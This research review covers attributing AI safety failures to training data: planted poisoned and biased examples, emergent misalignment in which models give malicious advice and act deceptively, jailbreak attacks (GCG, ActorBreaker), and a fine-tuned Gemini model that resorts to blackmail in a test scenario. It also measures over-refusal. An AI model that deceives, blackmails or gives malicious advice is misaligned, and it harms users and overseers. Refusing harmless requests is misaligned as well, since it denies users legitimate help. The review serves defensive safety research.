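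Pan and colleagues tested a kind of harm that most safety classifiers aren't designed to detect. They planted 150 gender-biased examples among 10,000 biographies labelled with occupations. DABUF's auPRC was 0.474 on Llama-3-8B and 0.530 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.089 for a general-purpose tool that compares the meaning of texts. In this test, the targets were the model's own biased answers, which contained only an occupation and so had few innocuous words to obscure the signal.

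*LoRIF* describes a training example for OLMo 3 that was not planted. In it, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue set in a fictional future, and the response adds a disclaimer and then complies. Two gradient methods ranked this example first for many queries, but representation similarity did not retrieve it. The researchers had searched for examples on which the methods disagreed this way, so the case doesn't show how often gradient methods retrieve examples that similarity misses. The example may also rank first for many queries just because its gradient is unusual.

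*Probe based data attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, criticises existing benchmarks for relying on deliberately poisoned datasets. It instead studies a harmful behaviour that emerged during OLMo 2's training on preference data. This is closer to the problem developers face, but nobody knows in advance which examples caused the behaviour, so checking a ranking of them requires retraining the model.

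### Harmful content and marginal value

The labels in these tests describe what an example contains, which can differ from its effect on the model. Suppose that any 20 of 250 planted examples are enough to break a model's refusals. Removing just one of the 250 would then change almost nothing, so each has a leave-one-out value near zero. A score that estimated these values perfectly would fail the test, while a classifier that made no use of the model could pass it. Low auPRCs in these tests are therefore weaker evidence against influence functions than they seem.

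The labels also can't show whether a score ranks sound refusals well, because reordering the refusals among themselves leaves the auPRC unchanged. To test this, researchers could plant useful refusals instead of harmful answers. For example, they might add 50 refusals of an attack that the rest of the safety data doesn't cover, then check whether a score aimed at that attack ranks them above refusals of attacks the model already resists. None of the planted-example tests above did this. Even in such a test, a search for prompts that resemble the attack might find all 50, and researchers would have to retrain the model to learn which of them it needed.

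## Retraining after removing examples that damage safety

Retraining a model without the examples scored as harmful can show whether removing them improves its behavior. Several research groups have run this test on data that causes emergent misalignment, where the damage is large enough to measure easily, and a few have tried it on ordinary fine-tuning data.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after training models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

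One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including villains, and that training on bad advice strengthens the villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied directions in the internal activations of four open models that seem to represent these characters. Strengthening a single direction made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting single directions in misaligned models returned their behavior almost to normal. The web documents most closely linked to these directions contained recurring stories about villains and domination.

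If this explanation is right, many different examples can strengthen the same character, so a bad dataset should be highly redundant. Removing a few examples would then change little unless they had unusually large effects.

### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes retraining tests on three datasets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 training examples. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on one dataset at a time, using LoRA and a single pass over the data. They asked the model the 44 questions they had used to define their attribution target, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or whether it is safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. They counted an answer as misaligned if their judge model scored it below 3 out of 9. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were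 aligned.

The researchers ranked the examples by influence on the misaligned answers, removed a fifth of them, and retrained the model 12 times, using four random initialisations and three data orders. The table gives the results for career advice. It compares this method with WildGuard, a safety classifier that uses only an example's content.

| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
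|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | almost unchanged |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Each condition produced 5,280 answers, so the standard error from sampling answers is at most 0.7 percentage points, much less than the changes of 5 and 10 points. Shorter training doesn't explain the changes either, because the results were almost the same when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant. Ranking examples by length or training loss predicted very little. EK-FAC did slightly better than cosine similarity between gradients, which takes less compute.

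Removing the least influential examples changed the model more than removing the most influential ones. This may be because the remaining responses are more uniformly terrible once the least influential examples are gone. In one of the most influential examples, someone returning to work after three years asks how to explain the gap, and the response recommends claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the least influential, an engineer with 14 years' experience asks for advanced courses on agile methods and gets a link to a free beginners' course. The second response is poor advice, but a decent assistant could give it.

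The researchers had a language model rate each example for qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential for harm. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong. But choosing examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence, and the researchers have no convincing explanation of what else matters.

### Training on small subsets

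Training on the most influential 5% of the career advice (295 examples) gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, compared with about 20% for the least influential 5%. A random 5% made the model slightly more misaligned than the full dataset did. This fits the idea that bad advice is redundant and explains why removing a random fifth had so little effect.

Training on 1% of the data (59 examples) had little effect, but it lasted only about four steps, while the learning rate was still rising towards its maximum. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the length of full training, the most influential 1% produced most of the usual misalignment, and the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

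These comparisons involve only the ends of the ranking. To test the middle, the researchers sorted the examples by score, split them into tenths, and trained a separate model on each tenth. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a model trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points below. In between, the rate generally rose with the score, but not at every step. This is the best evidence so far that influence scores can order safety-damaging examples throughout a dataset. WildGuard's scores also put the tenths in roughly the right order, but the differences were mostly smaller.

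The scores may partly measure how well an example teaches bad advice in general. After training on the least influential fifth of the examples, the model gave bad career advice a little less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them. Some of the drop in broad misalignment may therefore come from the model learning the narrow task less thoroughly.

### Mixing good advice with bad

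WildGuard was at a disadvantage in these tests because every example was bad. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a dataset that was half good advice and half bad. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet when the researchers removed the worst 20% of examples according to each method, the misalignment rate was slightly lower with EK-FAC than with WildGuard.

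This is probably because the cut was small relative to the amount of bad advice. Bad advice made up half of the data, so even a perfect classifier that removes 20% of the dataset removes only 40% of the bad advice, and the rest still makes up 37.5% of what remains. With that much left, which bad examples are removed matters more than whether a few good ones are removed too. About 96% of the examples that EK-FAC selected were bad, so the good ones it removed by mistake made little difference.

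A classifier's accuracy should matter more when more data is removed. This would explain why the language-model judge did well in the risky-finance test from Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, where each method removed half of a dataset that was half bad. But the activation-based method, which missed more bad documents than EK-FAC, reduced misalignment to 6.14%, about half the rate with EK-FAC. Influence scores are therefore not always the best way to decide which bad examples matter most.

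### Replacing test answers with a concept

An attribution target made of a few harmful answers also contains everything else those answers mention. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test answer with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. If a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for a text x, and v is the direction, the attribution target becomes

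f(x) = v · a(x).

The rest of the influence calculation stays the same. The score estimates how much a training example increases the activation along v when the model processes x, whatever words x contains.

In one test, a fine-tuned model responded to a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, whereas Concept Influence traced it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

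Kowal and colleagues also derive two cheaper scores by ignoring the curvature and simplifying the link between parameters and activations. *Projection Difference* is

v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)],

where both responses answer the same prompt. *Vector Filter* drops the second term. Suppose a training response scores 5 on the "evil" direction, and the model's own response before fine-tuning also scores 5. Vector Filter would rank the example high, although the model has little to learn from it. Projection Difference would give it 0. The price is that the model has to generate a response to every training prompt. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

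The retraining tests used four datasets, which covered extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was benign and half was misaligned. A judge scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest worked better on all four datasets than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples that Concept Influence ranked highest often made the model more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a score of about 10 after training on the selected subset and about 1 after training on the full dataset.

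The scores that need little compute were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the dataset of mathematics mistakes, which look nothing like evil answers. For sycophancy, Projection Difference was the best method on the opinion and medical datasets.

The comparison may understate how well ordinary influence functions can work. Their target came from at most five of the model's most evil answers, while the bad-advice experiments used 440 answers and contrasted the aligned with the misaligned ones. A concept direction also draws on many examples of a trait, so some of its advantage could come from a broader target.

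### Filtering ordinary conversations

Kowal and colleagues then used OASST1, a public collection of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the English part raised its score on MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 38 to 67. It also raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100.

After retraining on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest, the model again scored 67 on MTBench, and its evil score was 0.8. Vector Filter did best overall, even though it used the least compute. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small subsets, but better when more than 10% of the data remained.

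This result is useful to a developer who wants a small, safe dataset, but the safety gain is only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that gain may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of training data.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF for a much larger test on Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset of almost a million examples. Most of it looks harmless, but harmless-looking data can still weaken a model's safety training. In a 2024 study by He, Xia and Henderson, fine-tuning on 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples raised attack success above 70%, while 100 random benign examples raised it to 13%.

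Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, as their targets. They grouped these responses into clusters and scored each Tulu 3 example by how similar its gradient was to the clusters' average gradients. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu. This experiment measured how the filter affected a model's safety, unlike their insecure-code test, which involved no retraining.

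They compared SafeTulu with the full dataset and with three other ways of removing 20% of it. The first removed examples at random. The second used a language model to rate the safety of each example's content. The third used the gradient score from He, Xia and Henderson, which subtracts an example's similarity to refusals from its similarity to harmful answers. The table shows the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, as a percentage averaged over three training runs.

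| Model | Full data | Random | Judge | Earlier gradient score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues describe the reduction as "up to 22%", a relative figure based on Qwen's drop of 10.7 percentage points. The drop was 7.7 points for the small Llama model and 7.0 for Olmo. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attack success fell by 4.7 points, a relative drop of 40%, but removing examples at random was enough to lower it by 2 points.

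SafeTulu's lead over the judge is convincing for Qwen and the small Llama model. For the other two models, it is less than twice the combined standard error. SafeTulu also lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, by 3 to 7 points compared with the full dataset. Over-refusal changed little, so the models did not become safer just by refusing more.

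The judge was probably a weak baseline. It gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at the cut-off at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of seven collections, covering mathematics, code, tables and science. Reddy and colleagues take the uniform rates for mathematics as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that nearly all of these examples scored 0, so random tie-breaking decided which ones were removed. If so, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and roughly three-quarters of the judge's removals were random.

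Smaller cuts give a fairer comparison between the judge and the gradient score. On the small Llama model, removing 5% of the data gave an attack success rate of 36.3% with the judge and 35.0% with the gradient score, and removing 10% gave 35.0% and 33.7%. Both differences are within the margin of error. The gradient score had a clear advantage at 20%, when the judge had probably run out of suspicious examples. At 40%, attack success rose to 39.0% even with the gradient score, slightly above the rate for the full dataset.

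Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in the removed data. Among mathematics problems that the model solves by running Python, the removed examples contained error messages 1.71 times as often as the kept examples. In one collection, requests to write a simple Python function were also more common among the removed examples. The researchers call these patterns suggestive and have not tested them separately. A simple first test would be to remove only the examples with Python errors and retrain.

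### Mislabelled preference data

OLMo 2's training on preference data introduced a more specific fault. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned to refuse harmful requests, but after this training it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction. For example, it always refused to write false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the user added a 50-word limit.

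Goodfire used a probe to find the examples responsible for the fault among 378,000 preference pairs. For 150 prompts that caused the fault, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between the harmful answers and the earlier refusals. They then ranked each pair by how closely the difference between its preferred and rejected answers matched this average. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful response rate by 63% in relative terms. An adapted version of LESS and a language-model judge did worse at this removal size but better at the smallest one. Scoring the data took about 12 GPU-hours with the probe and 128 with LESS.

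Many of the top pairs seem to have been mislabelled, since the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the two answers in the top 30,000 pairs worked better than deleting them and cut the harmful response rate by 78%. Swapping slightly lowered the model's score on a mathematics test, and both swapping and deleting slightly increased over-refusal. When labelling errors are this obvious, a developer may not need influence scores.

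### When removal has no effect

Some behaviours persist after the most relevant examples are removed from the training data. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers fine-tuned an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Training on the same prompts with answers from other companies' models largely avoided both problems.

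The researchers then identified 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates and 540 whose answers involved role-play. Dropping the date prompts had almost no effect on the confusion about dates, and dropping the role-play prompts had almost no effect on blackmail. But when the researchers kept these prompts and replaced the answers with the other models' answers, the corresponding behaviour disappeared. The remaining Gemini answers were apparently enough to teach the behaviour unless some of the training data taught the model to do something else.

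A removal test would give the date prompts a value near zero, but using Gemini's answers on those prompts alone was enough to cause the confusion. Researchers who rely on removal tests can therefore miss examples that are sufficient but not necessary to cause harm.

In the OLMo 3 filtering experiment, Rosser and Lee had similar trouble removing ordinary habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the fine-tuning documents contained such phrases, but removing the 10% of documents that any method ranked highest did not make the model use them less. Most of the habits, with the main exception of refusal, also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model only on coding problems. They suspect that earlier training had already taught the model to act as an assistant with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. None of these habits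 was dangerous, but a harmful behaviour that a model learned before fine-tuning could be just as hard to remove by filtering the fine-tuning data.

### Why these scores may not rank helpful examples

Shuffling the scores among the 80% of examples that SafeTulu keeps would leave the dataset unchanged, so retraining on it can't show whether the scores rank those examples correctly. A developer choosing among red-team examples needs that ranking.

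Low similarity to unsafe answers is also a poor sign of safety value. Reddy and colleagues' filter removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, but 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two safety collections that include refusals. One of the removed examples paired a request about trading illegal pornography with a one-sentence refusal. If the developer ranked examples by low similarity, many mathematics problems would probably rank above sound refusals.

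Attack success fell even though the filter removed some refusals. Those refusals may have been redundant, or the benefit of removing other examples may have outweighed the loss. Putting only the refusals back and retraining would help show which explanation is right. Losing useful refusals might also explain why removing 40% of the data cancelled the improvement.

In the bad-advice datasets, the lowest-ranked examples are the least harmful, but they still do harm. Fine-tuning on the least influential 5% of examples made about 20% of the model's answers misaligned, up from less than 5% beforehand.

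In the five lowest-ranked pairs in Goodfire's ranking, the preferred answer is always a refusal, but one of those answers refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. More examples like that might reduce attack success, but they would also teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

Helpful examples are also harder to test by removal. Bad career advice raised misalignment from under 5% to about 45%, so a filter could lower it substantially. Gupta and colleagues' safety fine-tuning reduced attack success to 2–3%. If a developer removed the best fifth of the refusals used in that training and the rest taught similar behaviour, attack success might change by less than it does between two runs on identical data. The retraining test could then fail to distinguish an excellent ranking of refusals from a random one.

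## Retraining experiments on refusal examples

Few researchers have retrained a model to find out which refusals in its training data make it safer. Reddy and colleagues lowered attack success by removing a fifth of Tulu 3, but they were looking for data that damages safety. Three other studies from 2026 deleted the examples that affect refusal, changed their weight or rewrote their responses.

### Deleting and upweighting influential examples

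Luo and colleagues ran their safety experiment on OLMo2-7B, with 64,000 training examples from the same Tulu 3 collection. They used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their estimated effect on the average log-likelihood of refusals to 300 harmful prompts, 100 each from HarmBench, WildJailbreak and WildGuard. They then selected the 1,600 examples (2.5%) estimated to strengthen refusal most and the 1,600 estimated to weaken it most.

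As in their other experiments, Luo and colleagues deleted each group, doubled its weight or replaced its responses, and did the same to random examples. They drew the replacements from 100 stock refusals, which mention safety policies or harmful content, and 20 stock compliant responses, which resemble "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." Higher scores are meant to be better in every column of the table, and they interpret a low XSTest score as over-refusal.

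| Change | Examples changed | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Top | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Deleted | Bottom | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Weight doubled | Top | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Weight doubled | Bottom | 0.784 | 0.863 | 0.544 |
| Weight doubled | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
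| Rewritten as refusals | Top | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Bottom | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Top | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Bottom | 0.471 | 0.584 | 0.420 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

The retraining results did not match the ranking. On WildJailbreak, the score fell from 0.792 to 0.784 without the top group and to 0.763 without a random group, although removing the top group should have weakened refusal more. Deleting the bottom group gave the same scores as deleting the top group on both WildJailbreak and HarmBench, although it should have strengthened refusal. When weights were doubled instead, the model scored 0.863 on HarmBench with extra weight on the examples ranked as weakening refusal and only 0.816 with extra weight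 on those ranked as strengthening it.

These differences are too small to show that the ranking is backwards. HarmBench has only a few hundred prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 0.02, and the safety results have no error bars. A fairer conclusion is that deletion and upweighting showed no clear difference between the two ends of the ranking. Tulu 3 also includes whole collections of safety data, so thousands of other refusals probably remained after each deletion.

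Using 1,600 examples probably doesn't explain the weak results. Luo and colleagues tried groups of 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples and a range of weights in their main experiments, which were on declining to answer unanswerable questions. Larger groups and larger weights did not consistently produce larger effects, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction.

### Rewriting the same examples

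Replacing the responses had a much larger effect. Putting stock refusals in the top group raised the WildJailbreak score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 when the researchers put the same kind of refusals into random examples. Refusal also improved on two sets of jailbreak prompts that were not part of the attribution target. The score rose from 0.693 to 0.750 on Do-Anything-Now, a collection of jailbreaks that people have used in practice, and from 0.763 to 0.803 on jailbreaks from the TrustLLM benchmark. Putting refusals into random examples slightly lowered both scores. The HarmBench score barely changed, even though a third of the target prompts came from HarmBench.

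The XSTest score fell from 0.516 to 0.252. If this is the share of safe prompts the model answers, the model answered about half as many as before. A developer who gives harmful answers and needless refusals equal weight would consider the rewriting a clear loss, because the WildJailbreak result improved by only 8.8 points while the XSTest score fell by 26.4.

However, XSTest may not measure over-refusal reliably here. Rewriting the top group as compliance also lowered the score to 0.252, when it should have made the model refuse fewer safe prompts. The replacement responses contain promises of help but no actual help, so the model may have learned to respond the same way, and the judge may not have counted that as an answer. The score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts rose from 0.644 to 0.764 when the researchers trained the model on refusals and fell to 0.288 when they trained it on compliance,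 so it looks like a refusal rate, for which higher is worse. If so, training on refusals raised over-refusal by 12 points.

Luo and colleagues blame the extra refusals on the broad attribution target, which includes some odd responses. One declines a request for code that exploits a Windows vulnerability by citing a lack of necessary data, which has little to do with safety. The stock refusals may also be to blame, since *Refuse without Refusal* found that bare refusal statements caused more over-refusal than reasons did.

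The gain might also fade by the end of training, and developers care mainly about the final model. Because Tulu 3 already teaches refusal, Luo and colleagues focused on early fine-tuning, when the model's safety scores were still rising. In the experiments on unanswerable questions, rewriting the top group often caused a large early change that faded later in training.

### Value and leverage

Deletion and rewriting measure different things. Let G be a group of examples, G′ the same group with new responses, and S the rest of the training data. The effect of rewriting is

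v(S with G′) − v(S with G) = [v(S with G′) − v(S)] − [v(S with G) − v(S)].

The last bracket is the group's marginal value with its original responses, which deletion measures. For the top group on WildJailbreak, this was 0.792 − 0.784 = 0.008. The bracket before it is the group's marginal value with the rewritten responses, which was 0.880 − 0.784 = 0.096. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the new refusals rather than from removing the old responses. For random examples, the original responses were worth 0.029 and the stock refusals 0.032.

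Luo and colleagues use *leverage* to mean how far a behaviour moves when someone changes what an example teaches. In this experiment, the top group had high leverage and almost no measurable value. A developer deciding which red-team examples to keep needs to know their value. Leverage would be more useful to a developer choosing which prompts to give people paid to write a few thousand better responses.

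The experiments on unanswerable questions help explain how an example can have a large effect on a model without being valuable. In one of the top-ranked examples, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines because Alice is fictional. Replacing it with another response that declines can't add much. In a bottom-ranked example, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response makes up a vague comparison. Replacing it with an admission of ignorance would teach the model the opposite behavior. On OLMo2-7B, rewriting the bottom group this way raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 47% to 63%. Rewriting the top group raised it to 60%, and rewriting random examples to 50%.

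On a 1-billion-parameter model, Luo and colleagues also compared EK-FAC with TRAK, plain gradient dot products, cosine similarity, training loss and several other ways of choosing examples to rewrite. EK-FAC scores had the largest and longest-lasting effects, while most of the alternatives had effects close to those of random choice. Choosing examples by the size of the EK-FAC score, regardless of sign, also worked well. This would be expected if the score identifies prompts where the response matters, but it suggests that the sign may not reliably separate good refusals from bad ones.

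Part of the effect comes from the new response rather than the choice of prompt. Replacing the responses in 1,600 random examples with stock compliant ones cut the WildJailbreak score from 0.792 to 0.346, almost as much as doing the same to the top group. The choice of prompts mattered much more on HarmBench, where the score was 0.631 for random examples and 0.416 for the top group.

### Scoring single pairs through interpretable features

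Luo and colleagues changed 1,600 examples at a time, so their results don't show the effect of any one refusal. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, scored 200 training pairs one by one for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Half were harmful prompts with refusals, and the rest were harmless prompts with helpful answers. They mainly wanted to find pairs with unintended effects, so the study is mostly about refusals that do damage.

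The method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to represent the model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text. Habibi and colleagues trained one with 12,288 features and kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. A language model then labelled each feature, with labels such as "Violent / sadistic scene requests".

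For several thousand test prompts, they recorded the activations of the 75 features, X, and the log-probability that the model's response begins with "I can't", Y. They then fitted a ridge regression, which predicts Y from X while keeping the coefficients small:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

W has one coefficient per feature. A positive coefficient means the feature predicts refusal, and a negative one means it predicts compliance. Habibi and colleagues call W the model's symbolic policy. They score a training pair by taking a single training step on it and estimating the change in W.

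A training step can change the coefficients by changing how strongly the test prompts activate the features or how likely the model is to refuse those prompts. Suppose there is one feature, λ is zero, and two test prompts have activations of 1 and 2 and refusal scores of 1 and 2. The coefficient is then 1. If a training step raises the refusal scores to 1.5 and 3, the coefficient rises to 1.5. If the step instead doubles the activations without changing the refusal scores, the coefficient falls to 0.5, even though the model is as likely to refuse as before. Because a coefficient can change when behaviour does not, it helps to know whether the activations or the refusal scores caused the change.

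Habibi and colleagues use this to explain a change in a feature for requests that characterise religious and ethnic groups. Training on refusal pairs strengthened the feature's link with refusal more than training on harmless pairs did. Both kinds of pair changed the feature's activations by about the same amount, but the refusal pairs raised the probability of "I can't" more.

The regression is a rough model of refusal. On test prompts that were half harmful and half harmless, its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 68.0% for always predicting compliance. It beat that baseline by more on a set of harmful prompts of which the model refused exactly half, with 63.9% accuracy compared with 50%. Its target also misses the 12% or so of refusals that don't use the words "I can't".

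A pair's overall score is found by multiplying the change in each of the 75 features' coefficients by the coefficient itself, then adding the results. A positive score means that the pair reinforces the existing policy, whether or not it makes refusal more likely. Most of the largest coefficients are negative, including those for some features that respond to stereotypes, because the original model often complies with such requests. A refusal that raises a coefficient from −3 to −2.5 therefore lowers the pair's score by 1.5, even though it corrects a weakness.

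### The warthog story

The effects on individual features are easier to interpret than the total. In one of the 200 pairs, the prompt asks for a story about murdering a warthog and the response refuses. As a developer would expect, this pair had an unusually strong effect, compared with the other pairs, on the feature for violent and sadistic scenes, whose coefficient rose by 0.298.

The same pair also raised the coefficients of features for religious and ethnic groups (by 0.532) and demeaning requests about protected groups (by 0.204). It moved a feature for copyright permission requests slightly towards compliance. The largest absolute change among the ten features it affected most unusually was an increase of 0.944 for one that responds to trivia and ordinary productivity questions.

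If the last effect carries over to the model's answers, this refusal makes the model more likely to refuse harmless questions. But a person could have questioned the pair without this analysis, because a story about killing a warthog is not obviously harmful. A person could also have questioned the pair that did most to link the religious and ethnic feature with refusal, in which the model refuses to list reasons why someone might not speak English. This kind of analysis is more useful for pairs that look fine on a first reading.

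### Removing the suspicious pairs

Habibi and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning the dataset. The automatic method used only the overall score. It removed refusals that seemed to push the policy away from refusal more than a typical harmless pair did, and harmless pairs that seemed to push it towards refusal more than a typical refusal did. In total, it removed 86 of the 200 pairs, including 47 refusals.

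For the other method, two researchers reviewed the 48 refusals whose scores were furthest from what their labels implied. They looked at the ten features that each refusal affected most and flagged the refusal if none of the ten was both relevant to the prompt and changed in the right direction. This removed 34 refusals. The reviewers' agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

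They fine-tuned the model on each version of the dataset. A language model then judged the first 30 tokens of each fine-tuned model's responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 0.850 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 0.795 |
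| Automatic removal | 96 | 36 | 0.800 |
| Removal after human review | 96 | 28 | 0.840 |

Automatic removal improved accuracy by one response out of 200. Removal after human review improved it by nine, almost entirely by reducing over-refusal, and the model still refused 96 of the harmful prompts. The model with no fine-tuning was the most accurate. It refused four harmless prompts but answered 26 harmful ones, so a developer worried about attacks might still prefer any of the fine-tuned models.

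A larger test on 5,000 prompts, which used the probability of "I can't" instead of a judge, ranked the fine-tuned models similarly. The model trained after human-reviewed removal scored 0.867, compared with 0.843 for the model trained on all 200 pairs and 0.842 for the model trained after automatic removal. In this test, the untuned model scored lowest, at 0.812.

The improvement may have little to do with which pairs the reviewers chose. Removing 34 refusals and no harmless pairs cut the share of refusals in the dataset from 50% to 40%, which would probably reduce over-refusal whichever refusals they removed. Automatic removal left a share of 46%, and the resulting over-refusal rate was also between the other two. To rule out this explanation, Habibi and colleagues would need to remove 34 random refusals and retrain, ideally several times. They did not run this control, and each figure comes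 from a single training run. They also used overlapping pools of prompts to choose the pairs and to test the models. They acknowledge all of these limitations and call the result preliminary.

With the right control, the test could show that reviewers who see the feature effects are good at finding refusals that cause over-refusal. This would be useful to know, but the test would still not identify the best refusals in the dataset.

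### Filtering refusal out of OLMo 3

In the OLMo 3 filtering experiment, Rosser and Lee reliably reduced only one of the seven behaviours, refusal, by removing the highest-ranked 10% or 25% of the 25,000 fine-tuning documents. The other six included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, mentioning ethical frameworks, and leaning towards politically liberal answers. They tested each behaviour with its own set of 100 questions. For refusal, probes and the language-model judge worked best, and probes cost much less.

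One other apparent success was probably the result of a training run that went badly. The model, retrained after filtering with a probe, rarely mentioned ethical frameworks, but it also scored like the unfinished starting model on all the other behaviours.

This tests examples that improve refusal, and the result seems to contradict Luo and colleagues' deletion result. The size of the cut may explain the difference. Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% of a dataset with many refusals, while Rosser and Lee removed at least 10%, which may have been enough to remove most of the refusals. The selection methods also differ. Luo and colleagues chose examples only by influence, whereas the judge and the probe select documents that display the behaviour, so they should be good at finding refusals.

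For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about which refusals are most valuable. If a filter removes nearly every refusal, the model will refuse less regardless of how the filter ranked them. A developer could perhaps get the same result by searching for phrases like "I can't help with that". A more informative test would train one model without the high-ranked refusals and another without an equal number of low-ranked ones, then compare the two.

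Rosser and Lee also tested whether the high-ranked documents were enough to produce refusal. The model they had trained only on coding problems refused no more often than the starting model. When they added the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal, the refusal rate rose above that of the model trained without the top 10%.

Together with the removal results, this is good evidence that the selected documents teach refusal. But that model is easy to beat because the filter had already reduced its refusals, and the post does not mention a matching run with random non-coding documents added. A quarter of the data is about 6,250 documents, which is far too many to show the effect of any single example.

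Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes a dataset change that restored refusals, but the change dealt with preference pairs that damaged safety by favouring compliance with harmful requests, often requests set in a fictional world.

### Why refusal was the exception

Fine-tuning may teach the other behaviours through faint signals spread across most of the data, which would be hard to filter out. Rosser and Lee think it more likely that the model already had these behaviours, as part of one or more assistant characters. OLMo 3's "mid-training" stage includes instructions and worked reasoning, so the model had already been trained on plenty of assistant-style text.

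Rosser and Lee took the model from before fine-tuning and started its reasoning with the word "Okay". This made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the whole difference disappeared, but refusal did not increase at all. In another test, they cut off responses from the published OLMo 3 model just before a behaviour appeared and had the model from before fine-tuning continue them. It showed most of the behaviours by itself, but not refusal or telling users that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee conclude that fine-tuning did teach those two.

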